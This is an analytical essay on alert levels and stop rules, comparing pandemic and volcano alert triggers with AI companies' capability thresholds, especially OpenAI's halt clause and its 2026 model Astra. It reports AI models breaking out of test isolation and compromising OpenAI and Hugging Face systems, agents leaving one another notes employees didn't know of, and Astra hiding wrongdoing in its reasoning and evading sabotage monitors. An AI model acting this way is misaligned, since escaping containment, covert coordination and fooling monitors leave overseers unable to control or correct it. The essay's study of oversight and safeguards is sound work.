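On June 1, 2024, WHO's member states added a higher level to the regulations. An international emergency becomes a "pandemic emergency" if a communicable disease has spread widely in several states, exceeds the capacity of their health systems, causes substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid, coordinated international action. A high risk of meeting any of the first three conditions counts as meeting it.

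Swine flu on June 11, 2009, would have met the condition on spread. It would probably have failed the condition on health systems, since WHO officials said hospitals were mostly coping. It could still have met that condition if the director-general thought there was a high risk that they soon wouldn't be. The new trigger is tied much more closely to the harm than phase 6 was, but it relies much more on judgment.

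The level obliges states to do very little. WHO's director-general declares it after consulting an expert committee and then issues non-binding recommendations. States commit to helping one another and supporting WHO's response, including on access to vaccines and drugs, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". They have the same duties in a lower-level international emergency. The regulations don't require any country to close its schools or borders.

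The amendments took effect on September 19, 2025, for states that had not rejected them in time. The United States rejected them in July 2025, citing its sovereignty, and Italy also opted out. WHO did not declare a pandemic emergency in 2025, so the new wording went untested in its first months.

A separate pandemic agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would again make vaccine supplies depend on a declaration by WHO, this time with a trigger that takes account of harm. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

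### What would settle the point for AI

AI capability thresholds are much like phase 6. A company can test a capability early, but the result is a warning of harm only if certain assumptions hold. In Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm, a capability test mainly bears on one factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, but not how many people would use it to attempt an attack or how well their targets would be defended.

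To find out whether a threshold predicts harm, researchers would first have to check whether test results predict what people can do with a model. They could give one group of novices the model and another only the internet, and set both the same realistic task. Anthropic's difficulties with biology show why this check matters. The quick tests that its models passed were about as informative about the actual danger as the count of 1,307 Australian cases was about deaths.

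It is harder to study whether success in a trial leads to harm in the world. If a company adds safeguards once a model crosses a threshold and nothing bad happens, either the safeguards worked or the threshold was too low. Models with published weights offer a better comparison because users can remove the safeguards. If several such models passed a cyber threshold and serious attacks did not increase over the following year, the threshold would look like a poor predictor of harm. A sharp increase soon after each release would suggest that it was a good one.

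This method works for common harms such as fraud and hacking but is nearly useless for rare catastrophes. If 20 models pass a threshold and none causes a catastrophe, the risk from each could still be almost 14% at 95% confidence, even if the models were independent of one another. Waiting for enough catastrophes to improve the estimate would be unacceptable because of the harm they would cause.

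But a threshold doesn't have to be very accurate to justify a fixed action. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 9 of them along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Only a third of the 27 flagged models are dangerous, so by the evacuation rule, an action that would prevent the harm is worthwhile if the harm is more than three times the loss the action causes. Stricter security for a model's weights would easily meet that standard. A halt of several months would also meet it if the danger is a catastrophe, but not if it is a moderate rise in online fraud.

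A company could tie different actions to different evidence, as governments could have done in the 2009 flu pandemic by ordering vaccine when the virus spread and closing schools only where it proved severe. A positive capability test would be enough for tighter security and a short pause, and realistic trials would determine whether the pause continued. The decision to publish a model's weights has to depend on the capability test and those trials alone, because evidence from real attacks would come too late.

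## Whether costly mandatory actions delay the declaration

A trigger has no effect until someone declares that a danger has met it. If the declaration means evacuating a city or halting a product, the person responsible may wait for more evidence than the scale requires, so a mandatory action meant to speed up the response can slow it down.

### The cost-loss rule

Under the rule for the two villages on the volcano, acting is worthwhile when its cost C is less than the loss L multiplied by its probability p:

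C < pL, or p > C/L.

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of $5 billion, and an action costing $50 million would prevent it. The action is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 50/5,000, or 1%. If the highest level requires an action costing $500 million instead, that threshold rises to 10%. A forecaster who puts the chance of disaster at 4% then reasonably stays silent rather than declaring the highest level, because the expected loss of $200 million is less than the cost of the action. But as a result, people who could have taken cheaper precautions don't learn about the 4% chance.

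Requiring a cheaper step at the same level solves this. The declaration could require only a $50 million step, such as moving hospital patients and bringing in buses, which would prevent $2 billion of the loss. That step is worth its cost when the chance of the loss is above 50/2,000, or 2.5%, so the forecaster declares the level when the chance is 4%. The $500 million action becomes a separate decision. It can now prevent only the remaining $3 billion of loss, so it is worth its cost when the chance is above 500/3,000, or about 17%.

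| Chance of disaster | If the level requires the $500 million action | If the level requires only the $50 million step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No declaration | No declaration |
| 4% | No declaration | Declaration and the cheap step |
| 20% | Declaration and the expensive action | Declaration and the cheap step, then the expensive action by separate decision |

Separating the expensive action from the declaration works only if people believe the two are separate. Papale objected that alert levels set off actions even when the scale mentions none. If every declaration leads to an evacuation the next day, the forecaster will still consider the $500 million cost when deciding whether to declare.

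Real thresholds can be low. In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) put the threshold probability for evacuating the area around Vesuvius at about 10%. A three-month evacuation would cost about €8,000 per resident. They infer from a government offer of €30,000 to families who moved away that Italy would pay at least €800,000 to save a life. If a tenth of the residents would owe their lives to the evacuation, it would avoid a loss of €80,000 per resident, and the €8,000 cost is 10% of that. The number of residents doesn't affect the threshold, because each one adds to both the cost and the loss.

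The threshold is lower still for the chance that an eruption will kill someone at one particular spot. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* uses 0.826% in an example for Auckland.

Volcanologists may wait longer than the rule allows because the public will blame them for a false alarm. Marzocchi and Woo point out that a 5% chance of a deadly flow of hot gas and rock may seem too small to a scientist but intolerable to someone living in its path. They recommend cheap preparations at low probabilities, such as putting the emergency services on alert and reserving buses.

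But some waiting is sensible. Suppose the chance of an eruption has just passed the 10% threshold and is as likely to fall as to rise before the next bulletin. By Marzocchi and Woo's calculation, officials should evacuate at once only if waiting would leave more than an extra 10% of residents unable to get out in time. Around Naples, where traffic could block the roads, a delay of a day or two might trap that many.

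### How often the level rises before an eruption

Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, compared alert levels with the start dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. For each eruption, they tracked the alert level from 30 days before it began until it ended.

| What the alert level did | Share of eruptions |
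|---|---|
| Stayed the same throughout | 39% |
| Rose only after the eruption began | 39% |
| Rose, then fell again before the eruption | 3% |
| Rose beforehand, but not to a high level | 14% |
| Rose in steps to a suitably high level beforehand | 5% |

Observatories had already raised the alert level before only 19% of the eruptions. About a third of all alerts were not followed by an eruption within 30 days. Winson and colleagues count these as appropriate because the volcanoes were restless. On that basis, 55% of all alerts were appropriate.

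Most of the differences have more to do with the available evidence than with reluctance to raise the alert level. Small eruptions often give no usable warning, and the level never changed for 42% of them. Volcanoes with a closed vent, where rising magma has to break rock on its way up, had a raised level before 29% of eruptions, compared with 15% for volcanoes with an open vent. Instruments made a bigger difference. The level was raised before 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and before 43% at those with three or four, which usually had other equipment too.

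There is one clear example of an expensive action delaying a declaration. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, ash columns rose 7 to 10 kilometres, but the authorities didn't declare the highest level because people nearby were in little danger. They waited until a lava dome at the summit seemed likely to collapse, so that the evacuation would match the risk, a volcanologist told Winson and colleagues. The delay spared villagers some weeks away from home, but anyone who read the level as a description of the volcano would have thought it calmer than it was.

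Having more people near a volcano needn't delay an alert, because it makes an evacuation more expensive but also increases the loss from an eruption, as the Vesuvius calculation shows. Across all countries, Winson and colleagues found no significant link between population and suitable alerts. In one populous country that they don't name, the alert level had been raised before 45% of eruptions at volcanoes with over a million people nearby, and before about 21% of eruptions at other volcanoes. Scientists there may have been more willing to raise the level when more lives were at stake, or the volcanoes near cities may have had better instruments.

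The data can't show whether costly mandatory actions delay the declaration. Winson and colleagues started with 291 eruptions and had to leave out a third, partly because of gaps in the records. They could not count the periods of unrest when nobody raised the level. They knew only how well each volcano was monitored recently, which may differ from how well it was monitored in 1995. They also didn't compare scales that require evacuation with scales that only describe the volcano, which would have been the most direct test.

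They nevertheless advise observatories to raise levels more readily, since only five alerts came too early, compared with about 150 that came late or not at all. Their count of early alerts is too favorable, because it leaves out the roughly 60 alerts that no eruption followed. Residents would probably call many of those false alarms. The advice still makes sense where raising the level causes little disruption, but much less so where it requires evacuating a town.

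### Guadeloupe in 1976

The high cost of evacuation did not stop officials from acting early at La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Earthquakes there had been increasing for a year when the volcano exploded without warning on July 8, 1976. About 25,000 people fled before anyone ordered them to. The prefect, the French government's representative, evacuated the hospitals and the prison, then asked everyone else to return to normal life.

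In August, scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant new magma was close to the surface. On August 15 the prefect ordered 73,600 people to leave. The next day he put the chance that nothing would happen at one in 10,000. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) report in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* that the volcano exploded 26 times in all, but there was no major eruption and nobody died. The glass turned out to be left over from an eruption in about 1530. The evacuation lasted up to six months and cost about $342 million, or 60% of the island's annual GDP.

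The evacuation may have been the right decision even though it was a false alarm. In 2007, seven volcanologists weighed the evidence that had been available at the time and estimated that, as of August 31, 1976, there was about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption and a 50% chance of no eruption at all.

If the probability of a large eruption was 40% and evacuating cost $342 million, the evacuation was worthwhile if it would have prevented a loss of more than $855 million. If an eruption would have killed a tenth of the evacuees, this threshold is about $116,000 per life. A volcanologist who visited in August 1976 gave a 25% chance that magma was present and a 50% chance of a large eruption if it was, or 12.5% overall. At that probability the threshold is about $372,000 per life, and the decision is more debatable. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making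 at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, think that a formal analysis would have supported the evacuation.

The cost didn't delay the order, probably because most of it fell on the residents, who lost their harvests and wages, rather than on the prefect. The prefect would have taken much of the blame for a disaster. The French president had asked for a zero-risk policy in May, and a 1902 eruption on the neighbouring island of Martinique had shown how bad the worst case could be. An expensive action delays a declaration only when the cost falls on whoever declares it, or on someone they answer to.

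The evacuation left residents with "a bitter memory", according to Chenet, Grancher and Redon (2014) in *Main issues of an evacuation in case of volcanic crisis*. Komorowski and colleagues add that the evacuation made people distrust science, partly because a few experts had argued in public as if each knew the truth.

### Mount Ontake in 2014

Officials did not declare Level 2 on the Japanese scale at Mount Ontake in central Japan, even though the action it required would have caused little disruption. That level keeps people away from the crater, which at Ontake would have meant closing the summit to hikers.

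On September 10 and 11, 2014, the Japan Meteorological Agency recorded the highest daily numbers of earthquakes at Mt. Ontake since an eruption in 2007. It left the volcano at level 1, the lowest alert level, which it then called "Normal". According to *The Phreatic Eruption of Mt. Ontake Volcano in 2014* (Yamaoka, Geshi and colleagues, 2016), the agency did so mainly because it had detected no swelling of the ground, no continuous tremor, and far fewer low-frequency earthquakes than had accompanied the 2007 eruption.

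Mount Ontake erupted at 11:52 on September 27, a sunny Saturday with many hikers near the top. Instruments picked up clear signs only about ten minutes before the eruption. *Looking Back on the Mount Ontake Eruption*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, reports that the agency raised the level to 3 at 12:36, 44 minutes after the eruption began. Fifty-eight people died and five are still missing.

If closing the summit for a month had cost $1 million, and an eruption in that month would have caused a loss of $300 million, closing it would have been worthwhile at any probability above one in 300. The earthquakes needed to raise the chance of an eruption only slightly to justify that. But the agency compared the signs with those of 2007, which is a way to judge whether an eruption is coming, rather than whether its probability is above one in 300. Attaching a low-cost action to an alert level doesn't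 help if people still wait for the evidence that a costly action would need.

Japanese law doesn't push officials to act sooner. Victims' families sued, and in 2022 a court found that the agency's staff had breached their duty of care, but it awarded no damages. The Tokyo High Court overturned that finding in October 2024, as Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths* reports. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice, leaving the level at 1 was unlawful only if it was markedly unreasonable given what volcanologists knew at the time. The judges accepted that the slight ground movements were indistinguishable from noise. The Supreme Court dismissed the families' case in January 2026 (Kyodo News, 2026).

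This is fair to scientists who have to interpret ambiguous data. It also means that an official who waits for clear evidence runs little legal risk, even when waiting is worse for hikers. The Japan Meteorological Agency did change the name of level 1. Ontake is at that level again in a July 2026 bulletin from the agency, but the name is now a reminder that the volcano is active.

### Whether people stop listening after false alarms

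Officials also hesitate because they fear that a false alarm will make people ignore the next warning. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond, as long as they understand why the warning went out.

About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), and some evidence suggests that false alarms weaken the public's response to warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings.

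A flood survey of 997 residents, also on PreventionWeb, helps reconcile these results. The number of false alarms people thought they had received was not significantly related to the actual number in their town, but those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate. An authority may therefore be able to limit the damage from a false alarm by explaining afterwards why it gave the warning.

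Recent work from Israel gives some support to the same conclusion. After a false earthquake alert there, public support for receiving warnings stayed strong, although people tolerated false earthquake alerts less well than false missile alerts (*Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning*, 2026). This is weaker evidence about what people would do, because supporting a warning system is easier than leaving home at three in the morning.

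The cost-loss rule can take this into account. Let k be the future harm from one false alarm, which arises only if the disaster doesn't happen. Acting is then worthwhile when C + (1 − p)k < pL, or

p > (C + k)/(L + k).

Suppose a false alarm would add 5% to the $5 billion loss in the next real disaster, and that disaster has a 10% chance of happening. Then k, the expected loss from a false alarm's effect on later warnings, is $25 million. The threshold for the $50 million step rises from 1% to about 1.5%, and the threshold for the $500 million action rises from 10% to 10.4%. The harm false alarms do to later warnings therefore justifies waiting for slightly more evidence, but not for anything close to certainty.

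### Anthropic's early activation of ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4, with the safeguards of a higher level, ASL-3, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them (*Activating ASL3 protections*). It could remove or adjust the safeguards later if the model proved to be below the threshold.

Anthropic's policy at the time made this easier. It required the stricter safeguards both when a model reached the threshold and when the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic therefore had to act when in doubt, as under the one-hour rule at the imaginary dam. It had also started preparing after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, because it expected that models might soon require the stricter safeguards (Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It said that acting early let it test and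 improve the safeguards before it needed them.

The safeguards were also affordable and did not stop Anthropic from selling the model. Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow range of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They add "only moderate compute overhead" and occasionally refuse a legitimate question. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems.

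A company has more reason to delay an expensive declaration than society does, because it pays the whole cost of acting but suffers only part of the harm. If it would bear a share s of the loss, its own threshold is

p > C/(sL).

If the company would bear a fifth of the $5 billion loss in the earlier example, it would take the $50 million step once the chance of harm passed 5%, but would put off the $500 million action until the chance passed 50%. For society as a whole, the thresholds are 1% and 10%. Fines and liability raise s, and so does a company's concern for people outside it. A company that cared about everyone's losses as much as its own would have the same thresholds as society.

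Anthropic seems to have acted differently in February 2026 than when it moved early on ASL-3. It could no longer easily rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold for AI research, but it declared the model below the threshold and published a sabotage report, which was much less burdensome than applying the higher level. This contrast fits the idea that companies declare early when the required action is a manageable burden. But Anthropic may have had better evidence that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold, and two decisions about different dangers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

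A provisional declaration can also keep costs down, because a company can take the steps it can afford and leave open whether it must take others. In a discussion of the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked whether treating Opus 4 only as if it had reached the level meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment.

Outside evaluators could help test whether costly requirements delay declarations by recording when they first think a model may have reached a threshold. If companies regularly declared the level within weeks when it required better security, but took many months when it required a halt, the halt requirement would be the likely explanation. OpenAI's decision to place Astra at Critical, under a policy with a "halt" clause, is a harder test of this than ASL-3 was.

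Companies can reduce the problem without waiting for that evidence. A declaration could require tighter security and a notice to outside evaluators within days, while whether to stop development could be a separate decision with its own deadline. Without that deadline, a company could declare the level promptly and then postpone the decision about stopping indefinitely.

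## Whether a company keeps a stop rule it wrote for itself

OpenAI had written that it would stop developing any model that reached Critical. In August 2026, it could no longer rule out that level for its model Astra. It paused some of its training for two weeks, kept its largest training run on hold for longer, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on the exact wording of the rule, which it had changed in 2025.

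### From a limit on risk to a missing standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could develop a model further only if its risk with safeguards was high or lower, and release it only if that risk was medium or lower. A model rated critical without safeguards could therefore stay in training if safeguards lowered its risk by one level, and be released if they lowered it by two. While further development was blocked, OpenAI could still work on making the model safer. It planned to check the effect of safeguards by running the same tests on the model with them in place.

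The 2023 version includes an invented example similar to what happened with Astra. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can hold its risk at "high", and tightens security. Outside auditors, if OpenAI can find qualified ones, confirm that the safeguards work before development takes the model to Critical. OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test whether its response would withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture".

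In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the second score, called the repeated tests a "flawed approach", and decided to assess each safeguard separately. It also gave the drills a lower priority. For a model at Critical in cybersecurity, the new instruction was to halt further development "until we have specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Nearly the same instruction applies to biological and chemical weapons and to AI that improves itself. These instructions appear in a column headed "guidelines", although OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that Critical models "require" safeguards during development.

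Under the 2023 rule, a halt could end only once the risk had fallen. The 2025 instruction, read literally, only required OpenAI to write a standard for adequate safeguards. The rest of the 2025 document also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. If writing the standard took 10 days, building the safeguards took 20 more and testing them took another 15, a halt would last 10 days under the instruction alone and 45 days under the whole document.

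An appendix to the Preparedness Framework lists possible safeguards for models at High, but OpenAI had not written a list for Critical in advance. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it had almost 16 months to do so before the finding on Astra. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

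On a literal reading, the 2025 revision made the highest level easier to leave, but it also made the rule stricter by making that level easier to reach. In 2023 a model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. Since 2025 it has been enough to do this in many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI did not change a second test, under which a model qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

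Some critics noticed the missing standard immediately. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, called the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". Its main complaint about the safeguards was that OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that they worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism applied to the High level, where OpenAI had at least given examples.

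### Who can end a halt

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, appoints its members for a year at a time and makes the final decision. OpenAI notes that leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group is supposed to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible for most problems but fits poorly with an order to halt.

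Everyone who can start or end a halt works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected violations. Outside experts may test models or safeguards, but only if OpenAI thinks a case warrants it.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another company releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. If the other company has no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the last condition with very few. The announcement requirement is more useful because it lets outsiders know which rule to apply. OpenAI announced no such change in its August and September posts on Astra, so the ordinary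 rule applied.

### Astra in August and September 2026

In July, OpenAI had a security incident that did not involve Astra. The company was testing the hacking abilities of other models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week later.

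On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that Astra might be at Critical, and it told the public the next day.

| Date | OpenAI's finding or decision | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability | OpenAI pauses Astra activities that don't meet new security controls; the rest continue |
| August 18 | It will rewrite its framework | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training; its largest planned run is still on hold, and smaller runs continue |
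| August 28 | New requirements for the large run are in place | The large run restarts |
| September 1 | Astra meets Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | Some smaller experimental runs remain on hold |
| September 3 | Release | The general version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks |

The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It matters for safety because models often practise with real tools, such as a computer that can run code.

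The evidence for a Critical rating was strong. OpenAI reported that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra also got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws during training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra.

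OpenAI restricted its Astra model's most dangerous abilities at release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that a small group of testers responsible for critical infrastructure, including the US government, got full access. OpenAI planned to widen access for defensive work once it was confident in the safeguards.

### What the highest level cost OpenAI

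On a favourable reading, the rule worked. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, published it within a day, and released the model 27 days later. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). A company that wanted to avoid the highest level could have kept testing quietly until the release was ready.

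OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the models it watches. Many research jobs also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the delay was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

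Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the pause as keeping a promise, writing that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. In her view, companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards and don't have to fix the length of the delay beforehand.

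Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested why OpenAI would accept the drawbacks of a pause. He thought its effort was genuine, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). OpenAI had already lost its head of safety systems and several other people in similar roles. Resignations are the kind of penalty that could have kept the directors in the earlier example to their January plan. They can come within weeks, long before a regulator or a court could act.

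A comparison with Anthropic gives this reading some support. Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, but in February the company had withdrawn its own promise to pause. Days before OpenAI's announcement of August 18, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI, which had a halt clause, paused that month, and Anthropic didn't. But OpenAI's incident was worse, because its models broke out of their test environment, while Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake.

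The main difficulty in crediting the rule with the pause is that the July incident may have prompted it. In the week of August 7, before the company announced its finding on Astra, OpenAI's staff told a security conference that they were "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". In its post of September 1, OpenAI dates the two-week pause from the July incident and says it was meant to strengthen the training systems. A spokesperson also told reporters that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". On August 18, however, OpenAI had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

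The two-week pause that made headlines is poor evidence that the clause had much effect, because OpenAI would probably have paused some training that summer even if its framework had contained no highest level. The effects that can be traced to the finding on Astra are narrower, but they mattered. From August 7, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, applied its strictest security to the model, and paused Astra work that fell short of these requirements.

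### Whether OpenAI halted

The unfavourable reading depends on the word "halt". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists new controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights. If that list counts as specifying safeguards for a Critical model, the halt was over on August 7, the first day it could have applied. If it doesn't, OpenAI should have halted Astra's development, but it paused only the activities that didn't yet meet the controls.

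OpenAI has a good answer to this. The halt instruction applies to a model that has reached Critical, and "cannot rule out" does not mean "reached". For a model that OpenAI only expects to reach Critical, the framework calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards, and OpenAI provided both in August. On this view, it did at least as much as it had promised.

But the same answer means the halt clause had no practical effect. If Astra reached Critical only when OpenAI confirmed it, the halt could begin no earlier than September 1. In that day's post, OpenAI also declared the safeguards sufficient for release, which met the exit condition for the highest level. The large training run for future versions of Astra had restarted four days earlier.

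That can be a good outcome. A company that expects a dangerous model and has the safeguards ready in time shouldn't have to stop just to satisfy a rule, and OpenAI had promised to start work on safeguards as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. In the 2023 example, development also continued once auditors had confirmed the safeguards. But the example assumed six months of warning, while OpenAI announced its finding on Astra after a few days of tests.

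The clause is also vague about what has to halt. "Further development" could mean training the one model, training its successors, or all work that makes the company's models more capable. In 2023 OpenAI was more specific, saying that a stop would cover "capabilities-enhancing development" but not safety work. In 2026 it decided case by case, putting its largest run on hold while smaller runs and customer products continued. Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". That is a serious charge against OpenAI only if the clause is read broadly.

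### How good the safeguards had to be

OpenAI allowed itself to go on once the safeguards were sufficient, so much depends on what it meant by that. The closest it came to publishing a Critical standard is a short passage in its September 1 post. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from getting Astra to attack well-protected systems, and they must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. These are sensible aims, but OpenAI didn't say how often a safeguard may fail and still count as robust.

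Most of the evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. In one set of tests, with prompts designed to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. But expected harm also depends on how much damage each successful misuse does. If a successful misuse of Astra could do ten times as much harm as one of Sol, the expected harm per attempt would be about twice as high, despite the better refusals. It would be lower than Sol's only if each success did less than about five times as much harm.

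This calculation is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because refusals are only one layer of protection. Other layers block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and apply stricter limits to users who seem risky. A full comparison would need the failure rate of all the layers together, and a target for that rate. A large improvement on the previous model is good news, but it doesn't show that the protection was enough for this model, as the rule required.

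The evidence on Astra's own behaviour has a similar gap. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting security targets around them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's main safety document, to say that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and to clarify how the test related to the model's training. Both points would have helped readers on September 1, when OpenAI offered the result as part of its case for release.

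More worryingly, the card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the reasoning it writes out as it works, and less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading that reasoning. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. This made it harder to meet one of the two parts of OpenAI's standard, the rapid detection of harmful actions.

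OpenAI replies that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said in August that the company designed its training to keep models from learning to lie in their reasoning. That is a reasonable defence of the release, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding. But OpenAI alone weighed a better-behaved model against weaker monitoring and decided that the balance was good enough.

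Outsiders had too little information to check what OpenAI was doing. When the company announced its new safeguards, Forlini noted that it was difficult to say whether they were adequate because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called keeping a close watch on agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI answered that it had always watched its riskiest work closely and was now extending this monitoring to more of its work. The US government reviewed Astra before release, but under a voluntary agreement whose terms are secret. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president declined to explain how the review worked when asked.

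### The documents that came afterwards

OpenAI published much more about its standards in the months after the release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, recommends requiring companies to document their safety before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases like those used in other dangerous industries, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this documentation a rule.

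On October 23, eight weeks after the large run restarted, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company now isolates models in training and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of that isolation. On November 18, OpenAI published an overview of its safety measures for research, use inside the company and public release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Training now takes place without an internet connection, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

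As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework or any document it calls its Critical standard. The controls it has described are more concrete than anything it wrote about Critical in 2025, and a future standard could include them. They also show that OpenAI was still working out the standard well after it decided that Astra met it.

### When a company writes its own way out

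A simple model shows why it matters who writes the exit condition, and when. Let q be the quality of a company's safeguards on the day it halts, r the improvement it makes each day, and s the standard it has to reach. The halt then lasts

T = (s − q)/r

days, or no time at all if the safeguards already meet the standard. Suppose the safeguards start at 40 points and improve by 2 points a day. With a standard of 80 the halt lasts 20 days, with a standard of 50 it lasts 5, and with a standard of 40 it ends at once.

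If the company set the required safeguard level at 80 a year earlier, it can shorten the halt only by improving its safeguards faster. If it sets the level during the halt, it can also choose a lower one, and every day of waiting gives it a reason to do so. Even directors acting in good faith may believe that 50 is enough after watching the safeguards rise from 40 to 50 in a frantic week.

An open-ended standard also weakens the public pressure on a company to keep its promise. If a company ignores its own halt clause, its staff, its critics and perhaps its regulators will say that it broke a public commitment. Critics of a company that meets an easy standard have to argue instead that the standard was too easy, which is much harder to establish, especially without access to the tests. This has happened in the dispute over Astra, where nobody can point to a published requirement that OpenAI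 clearly failed to meet.

OpenAI still had a reasonable case for leaving the standard open. In 2025 it had no Critical model to study, and a list of safeguards written then might have missed important dangers. For months before the July incident, for example, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board that its employees didn't know about. Few people would have thought to write a safeguard against that in April 2025. A fixed list could have let OpenAI resume as soon as it had completed the listed steps, even if they were the wrong ones.

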